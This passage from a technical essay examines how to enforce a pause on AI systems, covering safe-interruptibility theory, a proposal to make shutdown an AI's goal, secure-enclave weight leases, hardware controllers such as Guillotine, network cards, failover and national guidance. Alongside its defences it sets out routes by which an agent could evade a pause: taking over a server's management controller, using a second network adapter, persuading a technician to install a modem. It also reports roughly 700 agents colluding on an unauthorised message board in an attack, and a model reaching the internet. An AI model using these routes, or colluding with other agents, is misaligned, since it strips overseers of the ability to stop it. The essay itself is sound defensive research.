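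They address this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. During the interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy such as "stop moving". They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent gains nothing by disabling the button, because it acts as though nobody will press it.

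Whether this works depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-run value *Q* of each action in each situation. After each step, both combine the immediate reward *r* with the estimated value of the next situation *s′*, reduced by a discount factor γ, but they estimate that future value differently:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next.
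- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next.

When an agent is forced to stop, the learning algorithm Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate and learns that situations leading to interruptions are bad, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which is to update with an action drawn from its ordinary policy instead of the forced one. They prove a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to behave well in every deterministic computable environment, which counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

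This explains why Rainbow and A2C behaved differently in the gridworld. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, whereas A2C learns from the policy it is following. Leike and colleagues still had to change their code to make Rainbow indifferent to interruption, so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed.

The theory is hard to carry over to current AI systems. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C and the reinforcement learning methods that developers commonly use on language models also adjust the policy directly. In addition, the proofs describe what happens in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every situation infinitely often. To leave room for that exploration, the agent can ignore some interruptions early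 on, and the chance that an interruption takes effect rises gradually towards 1. A hardware pause is supposed to work every time from the first day, so the guarantee may not cover it.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when one server controls all the agents in a group, interruptions may change the joint policy it learns. Interrupting one agent could therefore affect how the others behave.

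Enter the Matrix instead proposes continuing the episode in a simulation when somebody presses the button. That suits a robot whose body stops while its computer keeps running, but not a pause that halts the computer.

Operators don't always want an agent to be indifferent to being stopped. If they plan to stop it at 2 a.m. every night, it should prepare by saving its work or finishing a delicate step. Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem of scheduled interruptions open and suspect that it may need a completely different solution.

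### Giving an AI the goal of shutting down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making optimisation pressure favour shutdown by giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down. Useful work would be its secondary goal, so a system too weak to reach the off switch would do that work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and stop.

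The proposal puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what software can affect. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying capability gives the AI a quick way out, and there is a simple off switch just outside it. If the designers worry that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they could set puzzles about human psychology that are easier than actually manipulating people.

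Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The AI might choose a disastrous way of shutting down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If its goal is to press the button, it might find a way to do so without stopping. If its goal is to be off, it might ignore the button and do something worse. He suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut down by pressing the button. Training may also fail to instil the intended goal. For instance, a model with an earlier instruction to complete every objective might postpone the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task.

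People might come to depend on an AI that stops years later, when it finds a way out. An AI might also waste effort on escape attempts, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it optimal to give up after a short while.

A pause triggered by a misbehaviour detector also gives an agent that wants to stop a reason to misbehave. Conitzer's design reduces this risk by offering an easier exit, but only if taking that exit is easier than misbehaving with any dangerous capability.

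Conitzer also sketches an informal theorem that the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI, given four assumptions. For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption looks especially fragile, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer presents the theorem mainly to show how much would have to go right, and he recommends the technique only as an addition to other safeguards.

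### Circuits that used effects their designers left out

All of these models specify in advance how an agent could get round a switch. Experiments with evolved electronics give a reason to doubt that designers can list every route.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. Each of the 50 candidates in a generation was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells on a real chip. A clock would have made the task easy, but the circuit had none, and its cells responded about 100,000 times faster than the tones they had to distinguish. After roughly 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

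Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had intended its cells to act as logic gates, but the search used whatever the transistors physically did.

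*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without any capacitors. Because oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, though some of them stopped when a nearby soldering iron was disconnected. Some other circuits got high scores by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. An earlier circuit worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it used the instrument as a path to ground.

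Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution in hardware can exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". This matters for a pause because its designers usually argue that software can't reach the enforcement point through the connections they know about. Software also affects a chip's power use, heat and pattern of memory access. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly accesses some rows of memory and can thereby change data in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to write.

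The comparison has limits. Thompson's search made about 250,000 trials on the physical chip over two or three weeks, and each returned a precise score. An AI agent would rarely get that kind of feedback about a pause mechanism, unless developers trained it on machines where successful interference raised its reward. The evolved circuits were also fragile. When Layzell's team swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A developer can exploit both limits by stopping to investigate after the first failed attempt on a pause, so that an agent gets few tries, and by varying the hardware.

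Simulation is a poor substitute for tests on real equipment here. When researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, the simulated versions failed to oscillate. The circuit that depended on the oscilloscope worked in simulation, but only when the simulation included the oscilloscope.

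## What do secure enclaves add, and what do they leave exposed?

A secure enclave runs a program that the machine's administrator can't read or alter through software. This removes most of the ways an administrator could defeat a software-only pause. But the administrator can still stop the enclave, so it can enforce a pause only if the AI system can't run without it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's usual definition. An enclave must keep outsiders from viewing or changing the data it is using, and from changing its code. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators and even the machine's owner.

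Some enclaves protect much more software than others. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, which leaves little code to trust but forces developers to split the program in two. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software can run unchanged. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) says manufacturers introduced protected virtual machines because the earlier enclaves were hard to program.

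### How an enclave starts and receives its secrets

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to run its model in a protected virtual machine. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are on an ordinary disk in encrypted form. A separate key service holds the key that decrypts them. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe a startup sequence along these lines:

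1. The server's ordinary software copies the program's starting image into memory and hands it to the processor. The image can't contain any secrets, because the administrator can read it on the disk.
2. The processor computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image. This fingerprint is called the measurement.
3. As the program runs, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The encryption key stays inside the hardware, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
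4. The program generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the processor for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, the processor's model and firmware version, and the new public key. The processor signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the versions it has approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key that can decrypt this reply.

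An attacker could copy a genuine report and present it from an unprotected machine, but couldn't read the reply, because the private key never left the enclave. The key service can also require a nonce in each report, which proves that the report is new.

The company can use attestation to protect its monitor. If the monitor and its settings are part of the starting image, an administrator who removes the monitor or switches off its alarms also changes the measurement. The altered program will start, but it can't run the model because the key service won't release the weights key to it.

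The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. A program can add code later, and the attestation report won't show it. The starting code therefore has to check the signature on everything it loads, and each piece of loaded code has to do the same. ANSSI found in October 2025 that customers couldn't verify this whole chain for protected virtual machines on any current cloud service. For example, cloud companies often supply startup firmware that customers can't inspect. An AI developer with its own servers can avoid this problem, though doing so takes considerable expertise.

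Somebody must also decide which measurements to approve. If an intruder inserts malicious code during the build, as happened at SolarWinds, the key service may approve the measurement of a compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties separately build the program from the same source code and compare the results. An intruder would then have to compromise every build in the same way.

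### Extending the protection to GPUs

For a large language model, the protected area has to include the GPUs as well as the central processor, because the weights have to be copied to the GPUs and stay there in usable form.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite NVIDIA's H100 as a chip with built-in support for secure enclaves. Such a GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it into private memory and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also switches off debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing. The data can come directly from an outside source that checks the GPU's attestation, or from an enclave on the CPU that decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU.

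If an accelerator lacks these features, a company can reserve it for the enclave on the central processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this arrangement isn't fully secure, partly because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Large models run across many GPUs, and the links between those GPUs also need protection.

An enclave that keeps administrators out of the model's memory also keeps out the people who oversee the model. Guillotine's "severed" level lets staff examine a frozen model, but staff outside an enclave couldn't do that if its debugging tools were disabled. A detector that reads the model's internal activity would have to run inside the enclave, as part of the program that the processor measures.

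### Why an enclave can't force a machine to halt

Enclaves protect secrecy and integrity, but not availability. An administrator can't see or change what an enclave is doing, but can stop it from running. The Confidential Computing Consortium states that current hardware enclaves don't address attacks on availability. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, explain that the host's software still creates, pauses and destroys protected virtual machines. That software also controls how much processor time, memory and network capacity they receive.

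Suppose the company puts only its monitor in an enclave and runs the model outside. The administrator can no longer rewrite the monitor, but the model keeps running if the administrator stops the monitor, denies it processor time or never starts it. The model also keeps running if the administrator feeds the monitor a false record of the model's activity, which is possible because the monitor receives only what the host passes to it.

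The monitor can't respond by shutting down the server either. Cloud companies run several customers' virtual machines on one server and don't want any customer to be able to crash it, so a way for an enclave to halt its host would count as a security flaw. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares the threat models of four commercial designs, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM. None is designed to stop the host from denying service to a protected virtual machine. The Intel, AMD and IBM designs do protect the hypervisor from such attacks by the virtual machine, while Arm leaves this to each implementation.

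An enclave can, however, withhold something that the AI system needs and that the administrator can't extract using software. If the administrator stops the enclave, nobody can get it. The enclave therefore works as a dead man's switch, since interfering with it leads to a pause instead of preventing one.

The key to the model's weights is a good thing to withhold because the model can't run without them. An enclave could instead hold an agent's passwords for other systems, but withholding those would limit what the agent can reach while leaving the model running.

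### A ten-minute lease on the weights

Suppose the company uses two enclaves on separate machines with different administrators. The model enclave contains the monitor and the model, and extends to the GPUs. The controller enclave holds the weights key. This illustrative design uses the steps described above.

The model enclave sends the controller an attestation report. If the report is valid and nobody has ordered a pause, the controller sends the key to the weights with a ten-minute lease. The model enclave decrypts the weights into its protected memory and starts work. If it can't get a new lease before the old one expires, it stops the model and erases the key and the decrypted weights. The encrypted weights remain on the disk, so the model can run again later. Any unfinished work is lost unless the enclave encrypts and saves it first.

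The controller can't take back a key it has already sent. It relies on the model enclave's code to erase the key and the weights on time, and attestation provides a reason to trust that code.

The administrator of the model's server now has few useful options. Shutting down the model enclave stops the model. Blocking the network prevents renewal, so the model stops within ten minutes. Copying the disk or memory yields only encrypted data, and replacing the program changes its measurement.

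An enclave protects its contents from the rest of the machine, but offers much less protection against a program already inside. If an agent could run commands in the model enclave, it could look for a way to disable the expiry check. The company should therefore run the agent's commands on another machine and let only text pass between that machine and the enclave.

#### How long the pause takes

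In the worst case, a pause order arrives just after the controller has granted a lease, and the model runs for another ten minutes. OpenAI's 2026 procedure could already take an hour, so the total delay could reach 70 minutes.

A company could have the model enclave renew its 10-minute lease early, so that a short network fault doesn't interrupt the model. If the enclave renews every *r* minutes, it always has at least 10 − *r* minutes left, so it can keep running through any shorter outage as long as it keeps trying to reconnect. But it also has more time left, on average, when somebody orders a pause. If the order comes at a random moment, the pause takes effect after an average of 10 − *r*/2 minutes.

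| Time between renewals | Average delay | Longest delay | Outages that never stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | Under 8 minutes |

Ten minutes is slow compared with the 35 seconds that OpenAI reports for Control Room. The controller could also send a direct order to stop, with the lease as a fallback if somebody blocks that order.

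The longest delay stays at ten minutes only if the model enclave counts the lease from the moment it sent its request. If it counted from when the reply arrived, an administrator who controls the network could hold back a reply for hours and deliver it after the pause order. Each new lease must also replace the old one. If the controller added ten minutes to whatever remained, frequent renewals would build up hours of permission.

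The enclave also needs a clock that the administrator can't set. Reshetova and Bilbao list false time among the harmful inputs a host can give a protected virtual machine. With a slow enough clock, a ten-minute lease could last all day. Some processors provide a protected time counter, which avoids this problem. The controller could also limit each lease to a fixed amount of output, but an administrator could freeze the enclave with part of that allowance unused and let it finish after the pause order.

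#### When the controller fails

If the controller is out of contact for more than ten minutes, every model that depends on it stops, even though nobody ordered a pause. ANSSI likewise warns that when a customer keeps its keys outside the cloud company that runs its programs, a failure at either organisation, or in the link between them, takes down the whole system.

Restarting also takes time. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. Loading it at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, and longer if hundreds of servers are reading from the same storage.

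The company can run several controllers so that one failure doesn't stop everything. A pause order must then reach all of them, because any controller that misses it will keep renewing leases.

Permanently losing the controller's key is a much worse failure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and never switch off. A power cut could then erase the key and turn a temporary pause into a permanent shutdown. The company needs a backup of the key, but anyone who can get at the backup can decrypt the weights without a lease.

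#### Who can change the controller's rules

The controller's administrator can't extract the key from the enclave, but somebody must be able to tell the controller which programs to approve. An insider with that power could approve a program that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that uses its cloud provider's ordinary key service. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account finds the encrypted weights, edits the key service's rules and decrypts the weights.

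They also warn about old versions of the enclave program. When the company releases a version that fixes a flaw, the controller must stop accepting the old version's measurement. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key legitimately and exploit the flaw to get the weights out.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt weights. That wouldn't work if the same service also had to renew leases all day. The company could split the work between an offline service that connects once at startup to release the key and an online controller that only signs renewals. An attacker who broke into the online controller could then keep a model running, but couldn't decrypt a stolen copy of it.

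### If the weights leave protected memory

The lease has no effect on an unencrypted copy of the weights outside the enclave. Anyone with such a copy can load it on other GPUs, using a program that never contacts the controller. Changing the key doesn't help, because the copy doesn't need a key. One leak permanently defeats the pause for that model, even if every enclave keeps working as intended.

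An unencrypted copy of the weights may exist before the company starts using the lease. Developers usually encrypt a model after training it, and if they trained it outside an enclave, the weights have already been in ordinary memory and storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the model is encrypted or training the model inside an enclave from the start. The first option fails if a backup is forgotten. The second is more thorough but requires extending the protection to the entire training cluster.

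The enclave program could also leak the weights, because it has to decrypt them as well as receive requests and send answers. A bug in the code that reads incoming data could let an attacker run commands inside the enclave and send the weights out through the channel used for answers. Keeping the program small and limiting what it can send would make this harder.

Researchers will also want access to the weights, for example to improve the model or study how it works. Every exception for them creates another place from which the weights could leak. The company could instead let researchers work inside an approved enclave, but that would make their work slower and less flexible.

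### The off-switch built by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, built a small working version of this idea with the startup Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" that owns a valuable model and a "borrower" that runs it on the borrower's own equipment. The custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights and wants a "non-removable off-switch".

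In the prototype described in Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the borrower hosts an Intel SGX enclave that starts without a model. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and proves by attestation that it is running the agreed code, and the custodian then sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before each use of the model, the enclave checks with the custodian that the user has allowance left. If none is left, it rejects requests until the custodian grants more.

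To stop the model, the custodian switches off its own server. The enclave then can't get approval for new requests, so it refuses them. Checking every request avoids the ten-minute delay of a lease, but even a brief network fault blocks all new requests.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It showed that an enclave already on the market could let a model's owner cut off use of the model on a machine that somebody else administers. The two organisations also published the code, so others could repeat the test.

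COVIDNet is tiny compared with a frontier language model, though, and the prototype ran on a CPU with no GPU. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the prototype might not be deployable as it stood, because it was slow and still needed countermeasures against hardware attacks. Neither organisation reported an attempt by a hostile administrator to keep the model running.

The prototype was built on BlindAI, Mithril Security's software for running models in enclaves. An outside audit of BlindAI by Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi found one low-severity vulnerability and seven minor weaknesses. The vulnerability let someone exhaust the enclave's memory by sending it several models, which is another attack on availability. Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI and has moved to a system that supports GPUs.

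### Hostile administrators and physical access

Everything so far assumes that the enclave works as its manufacturer intends. ANSSI doubts this, because researchers have regularly found ways round these protections in the ten years since they appeared, some of them using only software. It concludes that enclaves aren't secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator, which is the threat that an insider at an AI company poses. It still recommends them as an extra layer of defence, because they make many attacks harder.

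Physical access is a bigger gap, because manufacturers largely exclude it from what they promise. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to withstand basic physical attacks, such as plugging a malicious device into a port, and excludes only sophisticated ones, but manufacturers' threat models are often narrower. According to Bertani, Intel's TDX covers one basic attack on memory chips that AMD's SEV doesn't.

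In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat the protections of Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, as well as the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both considered such attacks outside their products' threat models.

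Customers may not get a fix for a problem that falls outside AMD's published threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no fix for one problem for this reason, but AMD chose to release firmware updates in December 2025 for another out-of-scope problem, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* reports one company's sales claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which AMD's advisories contradict.

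A successful physical attack could break the lease completely. An attacker who extracts the key that a processor uses to sign attestation reports can forge a report from a machine with no protection. The controller would then send the weights key to that machine, exposing the weights. The company can reduce this risk by making the controller accept reports only from processors it owns, which it can recognise by the unique identifier in each report. An attacker would then need access to one of the company's own servers, rather than a processor bought elsewhere.

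Insiders who work in the server room are still a threat. One of the 2025 research teams named rogue cloud employees and data-centre technicians as plausible attackers, SecurityWeek reported. An enclave is therefore better suited to containing an agent that has taken over a server's software than to stopping a determined technician.

The risk of tampering is greatest when the organisation trying to avoid a pause owns the machines, because it can take as long as it likes and nobody on the premises will stop it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that manufacturers designed existing enclaves to counter other threats, and that using them to enforce rules on AI would make them much more attractive targets. They call for rigorous testing against these new threats and research into tamper-resistant enclosures that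 can cope with the heat of AI chips.

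## Can a pause be enforced from outside the AI's computers?

A separate computer, called the controller, can pause an AI from outside, where neither the AI nor the main machine's administrator can easily interfere. The controller has its own processor, memory, network connection and administrators. It can cut the main machine's power, network or storage, but the main machine can't write to the controller's memory or change its settings. A host's administrator can stop an enclave from running by denying it processor time, but can't do this to a controller, which has its own processor.

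Cutting the power stops all computation, but it also erases whatever was in memory, including evidence of what the model was doing. Cutting the network stops an agent from sending commands to other machines, although the model can keep computing. Cutting storage prevents the machine from loading weights or saving work, but has little immediate effect on a model already in GPU memory. If there is time, it makes sense to cut the network first and the power later.

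Most servers already contain one possible controller, the baseboard management controller. This small computer on the server's main circuit board has its own processor, memory and often its own network port, and it lets staff switch the server on and off remotely. On many servers, though, anyone with full control of the operating system can create new accounts on this controller without knowing its existing passwords. Unless the owner blocks that route, an agent that takes over the server can also take control of its power.

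Complete separation is difficult because a controller needs some information about the main machine. If the machine sends it detailed reports, the AI may be able to influence their contents, and a malicious report could exploit a bug in the code that reads it and take over the controller. Designers can reduce this risk by having the controller measure simple quantities itself, such as power use or the volume of network traffic. They can also put a complicated detector on a third computer, connected to the controller by a wire that carries only a stop signal. An attacker who took over the detector could suppress alarms or raise false ones, but couldn't make the controller restart the AI.

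### Emergency stops and safety controllers in industry

Factories have long used this kind of separation. The emergency-stop button on a machine typically opens an electrical circuit that holds the motor's power switch closed. In a hard-wired design, the circuit bypasses the program that runs the machine, so a bug in the program can't block the button. The circuit is also a simple dead man's switch, because the machine runs only while current flows through it. A broken wire therefore stops the machine too. Designers often add a second set of contacts in case the first set sticks.

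Machinery standards allow an emergency stop either to cut power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power. A pause controller could use the second method, giving an AI server 20 seconds to save unfinished work before cutting its power. The controller should ignore requests for more time, because otherwise the server could postpone the pause indefinitely.

The standards also require that releasing the button does not restart the machine until somebody gives a separate start command. This matters for AI because many servers start automatically when power returns, and cluster management software usually restarts failed jobs. A pause that relies on a brief power cut might therefore last only a few minutes.

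Chemical plants apply the same principle to computers. A process controller keeps temperature and pressure in their normal range, while a separate safety controller shuts the process down if they become dangerous. The safety controller usually has its own sensors and valves, so a faulty process sensor doesn't affect it. The equivalent for an AI server would be a traffic meter on the network cable, which would work even if the server's own traffic reports were false.

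The comparison with industrial safety systems is weaker for detection, because a safety controller can compare pressure with a fixed limit, but no instrument directly measures whether an AI agent is misbehaving. Industrial safety systems also guard mainly against faults, which, unlike human attackers, don't search for a way round them. In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders could reprogram the safety controllers partly because staff had left a physical key switch in the position that permits programming. AI companies could make similar mistakes, for example by leaving a maintenance laptop connected to both the controller and the main network, or by letting the same accounts administer both.

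### How Guillotine separates the model from its supervisor

Guillotine is the most detailed proposed design for a separate controller. Its mechanisms range from separate processor cores inside the computer to switches that physically disconnect the cables. Mickens and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop on operating systems and reported no prototype or measurements.

#### Separate processor cores

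On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the programs it supervises take turns on the same processor cores and share circuits such as caches, which hold recently used data. A program can time its own operations to work out what the hypervisor has been doing, and a malicious model could use this information to plan an escape. Guillotine avoids most of this leakage by giving the supervising software its own cores and memory, which are not wired to the model's cores.

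The supervising cores are wired to the model's cores and can halt them, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time, or power them down. They can also prevent the model's cores from creating new executable code or altering existing code, which is meant to stop a model from improving itself while it runs. This protection doesn't cover scripts, because a program such as Python reads them as data and carries them out. An agent that already has Python can therefore still write and run new scripts.

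The model sends a signal to a supervising core each time it requests access to a GPU or the network. Because a model could flood the supervisor with these signals, a hardware filter limits how quickly they arrive.

Routing every request through a supervising core could make the system slow. Fast network cards usually let programs bypass the hypervisor, but Guillotine blocks this to inspect everything. Large models constantly send work to their GPUs, and nobody will know how much the inspections slow them down until someone builds a prototype.

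#### Supervising software

The supervising software can be fairly small because it doesn't have to share processor cores among many customers or imitate hardware devices. Mickens and colleagues want its developers to verify it formally, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Researchers have done this for seL4, a small operating-system core. If Guillotine's software fails one of its own checks while running, it restarts the machine in the "offline" state, with the power and cables disconnected.

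The misbehaviour detector is harder to verify. Mickens and colleagues make it part of the supervising software but don't specify how it works. If it were a neural network that reads the model's internal activity, nobody could currently prove that it recognises every kind of misbehaviour. It would also have to process large amounts of data from the model. Moving the detector to a separate computer would prevent its flaws from affecting the software that controls the model's cores.

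Guillotine machines also identify themselves to other computers as hosts of a potentially dangerous model, and they refuse connections from each other. This rule is meant to stop models from working together to improve themselves. However, companies often spread one large model across many servers that must exchange data continuously, so the rule would need an exception for servers running the same model.

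#### Cables, power and people

The control console can operate electromechanical switches that disconnect the network cables and power lines. Taking the system offline this way also switches off the supervising cores, so the pause works even if the model has taken them over. But staff lose the contents of memory, so if they still trust the supervising cores, they have good reason to first use the "severed" level, which keeps the power on.

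Before loading a model, the console uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine hardware and software. People must also inspect the equipment for tampering and added hardware, because a model might persuade a technician to install something. A mobile modem, for example, would give the model a connection that the cable switches couldn't cut.

Mickens and colleagues propose legally requiring potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines, since Guillotine can't restrain a model that runs elsewhere. The design covers only models in use after training. The OpenAI model that reached the internet through a faulty network setting in September 2026 was still in training, so a company would have to extend the design to prevent a similar escape.

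### NVIDIA's BlueField and Sentry

Companies can already buy a simpler form of separation. NVIDIA's BlueField is a data processing unit, a card with its own processors that handles a server's network and storage traffic. NVIDIA says BlueField and its DOCA software can detect threats as programs run, control access to data and enforce network rules. Sentry, NVIDIA's product for containing agents, runs on BlueField-4.

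Only some of DOCA's functions can block anything. According to Lockwood, in *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, a component called Argus inspects the server's memory and reports what it finds to an outside security system. Vault intercepts file traffic and Flow intercepts network traffic, and both can enforce rules. Argus can therefore trigger a pause, which Vault and Flow might enforce. The speed of the response to an Argus report depends on the outside system that receives it.

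None of these three functions cuts power to the GPUs. If Flow blocks a server's traffic, a model on that server can continue any work that doesn't need the network. Sentry is between an agent and its model, so it can block the agent from getting new output. But the agent's own program may still be running and could carry out commands the model has already written.

A card can block only the traffic that passes through it. If the server has a second network adapter, an agent that finds it may be able to bypass the card. The owner also has to stop the server's administrator from changing the card's settings from the server, and should give the card to different administrators so that the same people don't control both.

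There is little independent evidence on Sentry. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Sentry launched on 28 September 2026 and aims to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries, but it doesn't report a test. Lockwood describes BlueField-4's security functions but doesn't test them. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, which is plausible for a card that already handles the traffic, but these sources don't confirm it. Even a fast block helps only after something has recognised the problem.

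### What keeps running after a local stop

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", because someone could cut the power or block internet access. That is fair, provided that anyone cutting the power also cuts the backup supply, but some of what needs to stop may be running elsewhere.

#### Failover sites and copies of the weights

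The more reliable a large online service is, the harder it may be to stop from one place, because companies design these services to survive the loss of a data centre. When one site stops responding, monitoring software sends users to another and may start extra servers there. Unless someone has configured this software to recognise the pause, it will treat the paused site as a failure and move the work elsewhere.

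A controller affects only the machines connected to it, but a company may also have copies of the weights in backups, on a research cluster or with a cloud partner. If those copies are encrypted and an enclave withholds the key, they can't run even at sites without a controller. Neither method works on an unencrypted copy that someone has stolen, or on weights that the developer has published.

#### Agents that change models

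An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that sends requests to the model and connects it to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if its first provider cuts it off. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

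Nguyen's conclusion is too pessimistic for an agent that is still on its operator's servers, because the operator can cut it off from every outside provider by blocking its network access. The conclusion is closer to the truth for a harness that has copied itself to machines nobody has identified. That harness still needs a model, so providers can hinder it by closing its accounts. However, it might instead run a published model on a computer it has broken into.

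Agents may also pass work to each other. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, into the Hugging Face attack. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Stopping one agent would leave the others with whatever it had already shared, so a pause has to cover the whole group, including agents that haven't yet set off an alarm.

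#### Actions already sent

An agent may have rented a server, scheduled a job to run later or installed a program on somebody else's computer before the pause takes effect. Cutting power to the agent's own hardware doesn't undo any of this. A company can stop its own agents, but any organisation whose systems they reached still has to check for anything they left behind.

### The UK's advice on halting agents

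The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. The NCSC warns that stopping an agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to quickly restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model.

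A pause is easier to enforce from outside if the parts of the AI system run on different machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends separating the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model, where possible. Staff can then cut the link to the model while leaving the agent's server on for examination. The NCSC's strictest level of isolation puts an agent on dedicated hardware, which also makes cutting the power less disruptive. Vermeer points out that shutting down a data centre stops everything in it, and a company will hesitate less to shut down a rack that runs only the agent.

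The advice also covers credentials, because an agent with a working password can affect systems beyond its own server. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire as soon as practical. It suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the password to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees it. If an agent uses models from several companies, the operator can keep all the access keys in one proxy and cut off the agent's access to every provider by shutting that proxy down. The proxy should run outside the agent's server, where the agent can't read its memory.

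The NCSC suggests adding identifying information to an agent's outgoing messages and using internet addresses that others can look up, so that a company that notices strange traffic can trace it and find out whom to call. This works only while the agent sends its traffic that way, since an agent on a stolen server wouldn't have the same identifying information or addresses.

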